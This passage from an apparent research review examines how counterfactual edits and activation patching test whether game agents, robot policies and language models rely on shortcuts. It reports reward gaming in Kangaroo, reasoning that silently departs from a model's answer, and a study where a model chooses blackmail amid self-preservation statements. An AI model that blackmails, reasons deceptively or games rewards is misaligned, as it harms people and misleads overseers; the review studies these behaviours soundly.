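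They first tested a famous claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel at one side of the wall, and maps highlight it, which suggests that the agents have learned to aim at it. If so, the maps should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. But when the team moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel's importance varied with its position. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle did not produce a mirrored map either.

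The other tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player travels along passages and avoids enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure, although the score should not affect where to go next. The agent may have memorized a route and used the score to tell how far along it was, which could work because the game is deterministic.

Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, keeping it fixed, or counting down from 3,000. All four reduced the agent's rewards to some degree, mostly because it died earlier, so the agent did depend on the display. This fits the idea of a memorized route but doesn't prove it, since the strange numbers may simply have disrupted the network. The maps were little help in predicting the drop in reward. The importance they assigned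 to the score hardly changed, and the correlations between changes in importance and changes in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27.

Moving enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their importance on the maps. This refutes another impression observers had, that enemies became more important as they came closer. The test did not measure the agent's movements, so the agent may still have avoided nearby enemies.

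### Making the games easier

Testing an agent on a harder game is not very informative, because a lower score may only reflect the difficulty. Blüml and colleagues therefore looked for changes that would make Atari games easier, or at least no harder. They collected more than 224 variations of 33 games in a toolkit called HackAtari.

The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari edits the memory of the running game. To freeze the opponent in Pong, it reads the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, it overwrites the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. The game then draws the picture as usual.

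The main measure compares an agent's score $M$ with the score $R$ of a player that acts at random. With $M'$ and $R'$ for the edited game,

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}.$$

A value of −100% means the agent now does no better than random play. If a random player loses Pong 21 to 0 in both versions, DQN's margin over the random player falls from 40 points to 6 when the opponent freezes, a change of −85%. IMPALA's margin falls from 30 to 27, a change of −10%.

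Each agent played 30 episodes of each version. The table shows three agents' average scores before and after some of the edits. The averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of results.

| Game and edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player colored red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
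| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

To check that the edits did not make the games harder, the team tested one edit in each of 15 games with people recruited online. Their paper gives 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the edited version for another 15.

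People scored higher on the edited version in 13 of the 15 games, and much higher in 11 of those. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the edit made police cars chase the player constantly but also increased the reward for each robbery. They fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the edit changed the maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the participants were tired or had learned routes that didn't fit the new maze.

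IMPALA, the best of the standard agents on the edited games, lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games, but its average over all the edited games stayed above the level of expert human players. These results can both hold because the average covers about twice as many edits as the 15-game count, and because an agent that starts far above human level can lose half of its score and still be ahead. Comparing IMPALA only with human players would therefore have hidden most of the losses.

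Blüml and colleagues picked edits that had already lowered the scores of most agents and that they expected people to handle well, so the figure of 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often IMPALA would fail on a randomly chosen edit.

### Whether a lower score proves a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, because the agents fail at edited games that people find easier. The human results rule out the explanation that the edited games are too difficult, but they leave several other explanations open.

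One possible explanation is that the agent cannot cope with unfamiliar pictures. A network that has only seen a white boxer may fail to find a red one, which is different from having learned the wrong way to box. The readable agents from the Pong study help separate these problems because they get the objects' positions from software. Recoloring barely affected them, but most changes to the rules of play still hurt their performance. They lost less than 30% of their score in nine of the 15 games. So the ordinary agents seem to fail partly because they don't recognize objects.

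Kangaroo has a different problem, a fault in the reward. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb up to her captured child, but as Delfosse and colleagues point out, punching monkeys earns more points. An agent that has learned to punch monkeys has done what the scoring rewarded, and removing the monkeys takes away its source of points. The near-zero scores show that the agent had not learned to rescue the child. The Pong agents, by contrast, were rewarded for the right result but relied on an unreliable cue to achieve it.

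Freezing the ice blocks in Frostbite is a weak test of PPO and IMPALA because they had barely learned the original game. Their scores in it were about 300 points, compared with more than 5,000 for DQN.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the agents' parameters were fixed while participants could learn during their 15 minutes with the edited version. Participants also always played that version last, when they had more practice. Practice probably explains some of their improvement, because they also scored higher in Boxing and Breakout, where the edits changed only the colors. A second group that kept playing the original game would have shown how much. The participants' practice cannot explain why the agents' scores fell sharply, but it makes the human scores a poor measure of how much easier each game became.

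The evidence for a shortcut is strongest in Pong. The team could read one agent's rule, they knew why it worked, and an agent that could not use it played well in both versions. They could also test for the shortcut by varying the height of the opponent's paddle while keeping the ball on the same path. If an agent relies on the opponent's paddle, its own paddle should move too high or too low in a predictable way. An agent that fails only because the picture is unfamiliar would not be expected to make that particular error.

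### Robots that follow the scene

A vision-language-action model uses camera images and a written instruction to control a robot's movements. Developers often compare these models on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a can of alphabet soup and placing it in a basket. Several models succeed more than 90% of the time.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of the tasks and tested ten models. The table shows the success rates of four of the models, in percent.

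| Model | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 |

Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, less than any other change except a new background. This could mean that the models can interpret different phrasings, or that their actions depend little on the instruction.

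Fei and colleagues tested whether the models used their instructions by giving them a blank one. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed on tasks that involve picking out an object, and fell substantially only on tasks with many steps. Because a blank instruction is an unusual input that might disrupt a model, unchanged performance is good evidence that the model was not using the instruction.

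Blacking out the cameras, by contrast, showed that the models depended on camera images. Success fell almost to zero when every camera was blacked out. When only the main camera was black and the one on the robot's wrist still worked, three models succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

The team also changed the goal, for example by asking for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup when both were in the scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object, in one case picking up the soup when asked for butter. This test is more informative than the blank instruction because the new instruction has a correct response and the arm's mistake shows what it followed instead. Testers can also look for the instruction's influence by replacing a robot policy's internal activations, which the next section covers.

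Fei and colleagues overstate their findings when they say in their summary that the models tend to ignore instructions completely. Rewording the instruction would not hurt a policy that never used it, yet OpenVLA-OFT lost almost 16 points and OpenVLA lost 50. The models seem to use the instruction for some tasks and not for others. Some may also react to familiar wording without connecting the words to the objects.

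Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed similar behavior in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they replaced the instruction to pick up the salad dressing with "xxx" or random letters, the arm still picked up the salad dressing and put it in the basket. When they removed the bottle, the arm reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and grasped at nothing. When they put a can of soup there instead, the arm picked up the can.

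These were individual demonstrations without success rates, and the correct response is not always obvious. A robot trained only to complete tasks has not learned to refuse a meaningless one. But grasping at empty air is a clear mistake, because the camera could have shown that the bottle was gone.

Zhou and colleagues also measured three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, on systematically altered tasks. All three scored above 90% on the standard benchmark, but their success fell to zero or close to it in most tests with moved objects or changed tasks. The largest exception was on one group of tasks with moved objects, where π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. In a separate test, the success of OpenVLA and π0 collapsed once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, while π0.5 tolerated up to about 0.4. The ability to find a moved object is therefore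 a matter of degree, which the standard scores did not show.

### When the scene gives the task away

LIBERO could not reveal that models ignored instructions because its test tasks are nearly the same as its training tasks. As Zhou and colleagues explain, a test task usually has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as its training task, and only the objects' starting positions differ slightly. A model that recognizes the scene can therefore repeat the movements it learned there without using the instruction.

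Suppose that each scene in a benchmark comes with $n$ possible instructions, all equally likely, and that each requires a different action. A policy that cannot read the instruction can do no better than guess, so

$$\text{highest possible success without language} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

A policy that ignores its instructions can score at most 10% on a benchmark with ten instructions per scene, but it can score up to 100% if each scene has only one. The benchmark then cannot distinguish it from a policy that reads its instructions, and adding more scenes with one instruction each does not help.

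*LangForce* (2026), which proposes a way to make robot policies follow instructions, reports that a policy succeeded in 44.6% of attempts without language and 47.8% with it. Because the difference is only about three percentage points, the 47.8% alone would give a developer no reason to think that the policy had learned to follow instructions. These figures mainly describe the benchmark, where a policy can do almost as well from the images alone. They do not show how much a particular policy uses language, since it might use every instruction and gain little. To measure that, the tester has to change the instruction while keeping the scene the same.

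More varied training data can help, but the gain depends on what is changed. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful runs with new camera positions, lighting, backgrounds, distracting objects and phrasings. Success on their altered tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. It rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera and from 81.0% to 85.8% with reworded instructions.

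The improvement with the camera is a real gain in robustness. The improvement with language is harder to interpret, because the team created the new runs by replaying the original movements in altered scenes. The arm reached for the same object in each scene, so the model could still learn to ignore the instruction. Bench-Capon's near misses improved his networks because they changed the correct decision. The equivalent here would be to show the model the same scene with different instructions and the movements each one requires.

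### Removing an option from a web agent

On a live website, even the first edit can send an agent somewhere else. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examined a web agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. At each step, the agent received a task, a simplified description of the page and a list of available actions. It was instructed to choose only from the list.

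Over 300 episodes, the agent took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% were not on the list. Many involved buttons or boxes called "Search", "Find" or "Explore" that the page did not have. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the agent tried to type into a search box that didn't exist, although it could have clicked a link called "Shop".

The team wanted pairs of runs that differed in one respect, where the agent chose a valid action in one run and invented an action in the other. They took cases where the agent's first choice was valid, removed that option from the list, and ran the agent again. In 38% of cases it named an action that was not on the list, and in the other 62% it chose another action from the list, so the list usually affected its decision.

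The 38% may combine two kinds of failure. An agent that ignored the list and repeated its first choice would count as having invented an action, just like one that made up a new button. The page description may also still have mentioned the removed option. A baseline edit that removed an option the agent had not chosen would help here too, by showing how often any change to the list leads to an invented action.

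The two runs in each pair diverged quickly after the first step. At the next step, the agent made the same choice in only 28% of pairs, and the pages it had reached shared about half their words. Aghzal and colleagues see this as a serious obstacle to comparing a model's internal activations across matched runs.

Some of this divergence was unavoidable, because the edit removed the action that had led to the original next page. Rerunning unedited episodes would show how much the agent and the websites vary without the edit. A tester can still compare the first decision fairly, since only the list differs. For later steps, the tester can compare task completion rates over many runs, but not individual pairs of runs step by step.

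The record of an agent's earlier actions can also contain information that a tester tries to remove. The web agent's input included up to three of its previous steps, and in about half of the valid steps, the agent chose a page element that it had already used. When the team disrupted the model's processing of the action list with random noise, the agent could usually still name such an element, because it also appeared in the record of earlier steps. To find out whether the agent needs to read an option in the current list, the tester therefore has to remove it from both the list and the agent's history.

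## Intervening on written reasoning and internal activations

A tester can also intervene between the input and the decision. A language model may fill in a checklist before it gives a grade, and every neural network passes its input through layers of intermediate numbers, or activations. Anything on the route from input to decision is a mediator. If $x$ is the input, $m$ the mediator and $y$ the decision, then

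$$m = g(x), \qquad y = f(x, m).$$

The input $x$ can affect the decision through $m$, but also directly. Suppose a language model writes that an applicant's income is too low and then refuses her loan. It may have refused because of that sentence, or the rest of the file may have led it to refuse anyway. The text would look the same in both cases, so the tester keeps $x$ fixed, replaces $m$ with an edited version $m^*$, and checks whether the decision changes as it should.

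### Editing a checklist before the decision

It is often unclear what decision should follow from an edit to ordinary prose. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule determines the decision from the mediator. In one task, a model grades a chemistry student's answer by marking each item on a checklist true or false, and the grade is the number of items marked true. Each edited checklist therefore has exactly one correct grade.

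The other tasks work similarly. For fact-checking, the mediator is a set of yes-or-no answers to smaller questions, which determine the verdict. For checking a claim against a table, the mediator is a database query. For predicting what a short program returns, the mediator is a step-by-step record of the program's variables.

The model first produces a mediator and a decision. The team then edits the mediator, changing it to imply a different decision if it was correct and correcting it if it was wrong. They place the edited version at the start of the model's response, leave the question unchanged, and have the model complete the decision.

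In one example, Qwen3-8B marked seven of eight checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. When the team changed one item to false, the model gave a 6. In another example, the model marked four items true but gave a 6 instead of a 4. Given the correct checklist, which had two items true, it gave a 2.

Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and switched off the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. The table shows the percentage of decisions that matched the mediator, averaged over the 12 models.

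| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| Fact-checking | 70 | 55 | 46 |
| Claims about tables | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| Program output | 46 | 30 | 23 |

Somov and colleagues emphasize the gap between the first and last columns, which is about 18 to 24 points on three of the tasks. This gap overstates the effect of the edits, because a model has two chances to fail in the last column and only one in the first. Qwen3-32B matched its grading checklist 85% of the time before the edits and 86% after them, but both times in only 75% of cases. Comparing the first two columns is fairer, and shows that the edits did little harm in grading but lowered agreement by about 15 points in fact-checking and program output. On the table task, agreement rose after the edits, perhaps because the models' own queries were often faulty.

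Qwen3-235B, the largest model, had the largest drop on programs. Its answers matched its own record of the variables 74% of the time, but matched the edited record only 17% of the time. For example, if a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, an input of 3 puts a 4 in the record and gives an output of 8. If the team changes the 4 to a 7, the output should become 14, but a model that can work out the program from its code may still answer 8.

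Somov and colleagues also had eight of the models pass the mediator to an external program that computed the decision. In most cases the gap fell below 3 points, and the team concludes that much of the original failure came from the difficulty of the calculation. Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because the models had to do much the same calculation before and after the edit. With the external program, a model only has to copy the edited checklist, so the test no longer shows whether the model's own judgment would follow it. Still, handing the calculation to a program is the obvious solution for a teacher who wants corrections to affect the decision.

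### Planting a flawed argument

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran a similar test on free-form reasoning. They had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, programming and law. They then placed each argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They scored only the cases where the planted argument disagreed with the reasoning the model had produced without it.

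They call a model's reasoning faithful if it meets two conditions, consistency and influence. Consistency requires the answer to match the position in the reasoning, unless the model openly identifies what it is rejecting and why. Influence requires the planted argument to change either the position in the model's new reasoning or its final answer. The table applies these conditions to four possible responses.

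| Response to the planted flaw | Consistent | Influenced | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it to the wrong answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Argues for the wrong answer, then gives the original one without comment | No | Yes | No |
| Drops the flaw without comment and argues for the original answer | No | No | No |
| Points out the flaw and returns to the original answer | Yes | No | No |

The second and third responses are silent corrections if the original answer was right. They are a problem for anyone who reads the reasoning to learn how the model reached its answer, because the text contains an argument that the model abandoned, with no sign that it did so. Oddly, the definition also counts the fourth response as unfaithful, though it is the one most readers would want.

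Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful. Most of these failed on consistency, so only a minority were open corrections. The faithful share ranged from 26.1% for Mistral's Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. By subject, the faithful share was 24% in programming, 28% in mathematics and 70% in law. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to fix a mathematical error before it can finish, which encourages silent corrections, while it can often continue a legal argument from a doubtful premise.

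Training may also contribute. Two small models, MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B, had faithful shares of about 60% after training on worked examples. Further reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct answers, lowered the shares to 46% and 51%. Rewarding the final answer does not train a model to explain why it dropped an argument.

### When ignoring an edit is good reasoning

A model seems right not to build on a mistake in its written reasoning, but *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) counts such recoveries as failures. In one example, Khanzadeh inserted a premise denying that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave almost the same answer as before. He reports such failures in 77% of 30 audited cases but grants that the behavior helps accuracy. The sample is small, and the result mainly shows that a false premise did not override what the model had already learned.

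An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored its written reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models often recovered from disruptions to their reasoning, but that inserting random text often made the remaining reasoning more than 50% longer. The models apparently read the inserted text and worked around it.

Corrections can help distinguish sensible resistance from indifference, because a good reasoner has no reason to resist a change from wrong to right. Somov and colleagues found that most models followed corrections less often than harmful edits. This is evidence against the idea that models ignore edits only when the edits are mistaken, but it is not conclusive, because the team could make corrections only in cases where a model had already erred, and these were probably harder.

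Another check is to tell the model that the checklist may have been altered and takes priority over everything else. With the strongest such instruction, Qwen3-8B matched its checklist both times in 63% of grading cases, up from 52%, but in 21% of fact-checking cases, down from 31%. Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the grading figure to 73% and left fact-checking at 29%. So misunderstanding the task explains some of the resistance, but apparently not all of it.

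Whether a model should follow an edit to its written reasoning depends on what the text is for. When a teacher overrules an item on a rubric, the edit is an instruction, and the grade should follow it even if the model's own assessment differs. When someone corrupts a line of arithmetic, the model should detect the error. In the program task, the altered record contradicts code that the model can still read, so an answer that doesn't follow the record is good evidence that editing the record will not control the answer, but weak evidence of a defect.

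### Edits that the model could have written

An edit may also fail because the surrounding text still contains the old information. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reversed an agent's statements about whether a log file was locked. Across two small Qwen models, this changed whether the agent moved the file in only one case. In the locked cases, the edit made the command to move the file more likely, but only by about a quarter as much (on a logarithmic scale) as replacing the entire reasoning did. The agent's earlier conclusions and plan remained in the text and may have been enough to produce the original action.

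In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) also object to handwritten edits because the model would probably never have produced them. They studied a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee whose affair it has discovered. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail. Inserting sentences from other models, or from the same model's reasoning on other runs, also had almost no effect.

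The team then had the model itself generate many sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Because the preceding text is identical, which sentence appears is random, as in a randomized experiment. A sentence that expresses doubt may still differ from its alternatives in other ways, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of doubt.

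Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept regenerating the text until the idea no longer appeared. They found that statements about self-preservation, such as that the model's survival came first, had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail, while sentences that formed the plan had a larger effect.

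They also used written reasoning to trace the planted hints discussed earlier. They chose 40 exam questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion had made a small reasoning model more likely to give the suggested answer. For each question, they selected a piece of reasoning that never mentioned the professor. They then copied its first few sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. As they repeated this with more and more sentences, the suggested answer became steadily more common. The written reasoning can therefore carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

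Part of this rise would probably occur without any hint, since all the copied texts ended in the suggested answer. Copying unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer would show how large that part is. The word "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in the hinted reasoning, a comparison that avoids this problem.

### Reading an activation and replacing it

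Many policies write no reasoning, so only their activations can be tested as mediators. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from these activations. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, a typical probe learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive when the fact is true and negative when it is false.

Activation patching is an intervention. The tester runs the model on two inputs, saves the activations from the first run, and copies some of them into the same place in the second. The effect is

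$$\text{effect} = M(\text{second run with copied activations}) - M(\text{second run}),$$

where $M$ is some measure of the output, such as the probability of approving a loan.

Probing and patching can give opposite impressions, because a probe can find information in the activations that the rest of the network does not use. Suppose a layer in a bank's network holds two numbers, $h_1$ for income minus debts and $h_2$ for whether the applicant lives in the countryside, and the later layers approve anyone with $h_1$ of at least 20. A probe can read the applicant's location from $h_2$ with perfect accuracy. But patching in $h_2$ from another applicant never changes a decision, because the later layers use only $h_1$. The location is in the activations because it was in the application and the network did not remove it.

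### Comparing a network with a causal model

Patching can also test a specific theory of how a network works. Atticus Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions for this in 2020. The tester proposes a causal model of the calculation, swaps a variable in that model between two cases, swaps the corresponding activations in the network, and checks whether the model and the network give the same output.

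For example, suppose a bank uses a network to decide on loans to couples, and someone proposes that the network adds the two incomes, then subtracts the debts and approves if the result is at least 20 (in thousands of pounds). The first couple earns 10 and 15 and owes 10, which leaves 15. The second earns 14 and 19 and owes 20, which leaves 13. The network refuses both. The tester takes the activation that supposedly holds the joint income in the second couple's run and copies it into the first couple's run. The network's new decision depends on what that activation holds.

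| What the activation holds | Result for the first couple | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Joint income | 33 − 10 = 23 | Approve |
| First income only | 14 + 15 − 10 = 19 | Refuse |
| Second income only | 10 + 19 − 10 = 19 | Refuse |
| Income minus debts | 13 | Refuse |
| Something the network never uses | 15 | Refuse |

An approval would support the theory, especially since the network originally refused both couples. One pair is not enough, so testers run many pairs and report the share in which the network and the causal model give the same output.

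The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses this score to compare methods of finding variables inside language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition based on the benchmark. When the variable was the position of the right answer in a simple multiple-choice question, the best scores at any layer were between 93% and 100% for three models. When it was whether to carry a one in two-digit addition, the best scores were only 65% for Llama-3.1 8B and 44% for Gemma-2 2B. These models may not add by carrying, as schoolchildren do, or the methods may have been applied to the wrong parts of the models.

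High scores can also be misleading. A network may spread one variable over many activations, so the leading methods, such as distributed alignment search, learn which combination of activations to swap. A more flexible search is more likely to construct a variable that the network does not have. For this reason, Arad and colleagues say that the best new entry, which allowed non-linear combinations, needs further checks.

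### Replaying one task's activations in another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used both probes and patching on robot policies. They studied five vision-language-action models and, as a control, one policy without language, in more than 420,000 runs.

The instructions were of six kinds: correct, blank, negated, about the manner of moving ("Move slowly"), naming the wrong object, or changing partway through. In every model that used language, a probe could identify the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy. The table shows the models' success rates, in percent, with correct and blank instructions. A model can recognize each object task from its scene, but the goal tasks all share one scene.

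| Model | Object tasks: correct | Object tasks: blank | Goal tasks: correct | Goal tasks: blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 | 0.0 | not reported | not reported |

On object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT clearly encodes information about the instruction but hardly uses it. It needed the instruction for most goal tasks, so whether it uses the information depends on the scene. The probe result is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe can tell a blank instruction from a normal one without identifying which object the instruction names. A harder probe, which had to identify the goal from π0.5's activations, was right 76% of the time in the part that processes images and language and 63% in the part that generates movements.

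For the patching test, Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations while it completed one task, the source. They then gave it a different task in a different scene and, at every step, replaced its activations with the recorded ones. For π0.5, they replaced the activations in the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements. They counted an override when the resulting movement was closer to the source task's movement than to the normal movement for the new task, excluding near-ties.

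| Model | Runs | Override rate | Success at the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The X-VLA figure is less reliable than it looks because 60% of its steps were near-ties. The bottom two rates are also hard to interpret, because a movement unrelated to either task would be closer to the source about half the time. When Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 random activations of the same size, the override rate was 45.5% and the policy usually failed. A rate near 50% could therefore mean that the replay disrupted the policy without steering it. The averages also combine very different rates. In SmolVLA, the rate was 79% when the replay affected the part that generates movements and 26% when it affected the part that processes images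 and language. In GR00T N1.5, it was 86% on goal tasks and 33% on long ones.

The team repeated the test with π0.5 on a physical UR10e robot arm, after training the model on seven tabletop tasks. In one task, the arm puts a soft toy in a bowl, and in another it stacks a gray block on a blue one. When the team replayed the stacking activations under the toy instruction, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 runs. When they replayed the toy activations under the stacking instruction, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 runs. The arm performed the wrong task in none of 49 runs without replay and in one of 48 runs with random activations.

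Finally, the team moved the source object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the arm reached for the recorded position. If another block was there, the arm picked it up, and otherwise it closed on nothing. Without the replay, the arm went to the object's new position.

### What replacing whole layers can show

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies learn movements tied to fixed coordinates and select among them based on the scene. They offer this to explain why such policies fail when someone moves an object a few centimeters, but the replay results do not establish that explanation.

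An ideal policy might read the instruction, find the named object in the camera image, store its position $g$ in a late layer, and move the arm to $g$. If a tester replaces that layer's activations with ones recorded during another task, the arm will go to the recorded position every time. The override rate will be 100%, and moving the object will make no difference, even though the policy uses both the instruction and the scene perfectly. A policy may already have found the object by the last two layers, so replacing those layers at every step removes much of the current scene's ability to affect the movement.

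The unpatched arm followed the moved object, which suggests that the trained policy normally uses the scene to find it. The replay shows that late activations contain enough information to produce a specific movement, and that the policy will carry out this movement even when it makes no sense in the scene. The LIBERO tests with moved objects, which did not alter the policies' activations, are better evidence for fixed coordinates.

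A more selective patch would change the goal and leave the search for the object intact. If the activations that represent "soup" replaced those for "butter", a policy that used the scene would reach for the soup wherever it was. In a related result from Grant and colleagues, editing the activations at the instruction's positions restored the choice of goal without an instruction in four of the five models, all but OpenVLA-OFT. Random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. So the later parts of most of these models can respond to a goal represented in the activations.

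In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, published in October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a newer version of GR00T, on 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. They replaced words in the instruction with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named objects that were not in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They kept the scene the same in both runs, so their patches could carry over only the effects of the instruction. Then they estimated how much each layer's activations contributed to the change in the predicted movement.

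Both models reacted most to reversed directions and blank instructions. Naming an absent object made the task impossible, but it affected GR00T N1.7 only slightly more than using a synonym did. This suggests that the models are sensitive to some parts of an instruction without connecting its nouns to the objects in view.

Most of these measurements used attribution patching, which takes less computation because it estimates a patch's effect from the network's gradients (how fast the output changes with each activation) instead of performing the patch. When Wulff and Cangelosi compared the estimates with real patches, the correlation was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the real effects had the opposite sign in several layers. The layer-by-layer findings for π0.5 are therefore doubtful wherever nobody checked them with real patches.

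Wulff and Cangelosi consider their results compatible with those of Grant and colleagues, because an instruction can alter the internal calculation and shift the movement slightly while the robot still completes the task from vision alone. Their measure compares every prediction with the original demonstration, so it shows whether the instruction affects the movement but not whether the effect is correct. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right", a good policy and a confused one would both depart from the demonstration.

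### Internal states that never occur on their own

A patched activation can be unrealistic, just as an edited loan file can describe an impossible applicant. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common kinds of patching often push activations outside the range that real inputs produce. This is harmless if the difference does not affect later layers, but it can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use.

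Suppose a unit outputs $\max(0, s - 10)$, and $s$ never exceeds 8 on real inputs, so the unit always outputs 0 on them. If a patch pushes $s$ to 14, the unit outputs 4, which may be enough to change the decision. The model gives the answer the tester expected, and the tester wrongly concludes that the patched activation normally controls the decision.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. In one task, the models continued sentences like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The planted pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved normally. Liu and Chen could tell which successful patches had relied on the pathways by switching them off.

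On the pronoun task, two common measures of the distance between a patched activation and normal ones were poor at identifying the misleading successes, with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46 (guessing would give 0.5). This weakens a possible objection to the robot study, that only 0.4% of the activations Grant and colleagues replayed at one layer fell within the range that covers 95% of normal ones. It also weakens their defense that random activations at least as far from normal did not reproduce the source task. That result shows that distance alone does not cause an override, but not that the replayed activations acted through the policy's usual route.

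Liu and Chen propose restricting every unit after the patch to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their ranges, with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version helped in some of those cases.

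Searching for the most effective patch makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways of the more visible kind, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. The search optimizes for the expected output regardless of which pathway produces it, so a high interchange score in a benchmark such as MIB could arise the same way.

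Such pathways seem rare in the smaller models when nobody has planted them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on units outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% on a subject-verb agreement task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the activations that carry the real information. The check cannot detect unusual combinations of normal values, so these figures could be too low.

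## Predicting how a model would respond to a change

Testers can edit a file or patch an activation to see what the change does, but a good explanation should let someone predict the result beforehand. If a model's explanation for refusing a loan cites only a recent bankruptcy, a reader should expect the model to approve the loan if the bankruptcy is removed, and to refuse it again if only the phone number changes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability. To have it, an explanation must be general, so that readers can draw conclusions about other inputs, and precise, so that those conclusions match what the model does.

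A correct prediction does not prove that the explanation helped, because the reader might have guessed right from the file and the decision alone. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the reader predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also compares two rounds of predictions, using both people and language models as readers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns the difference into a score:

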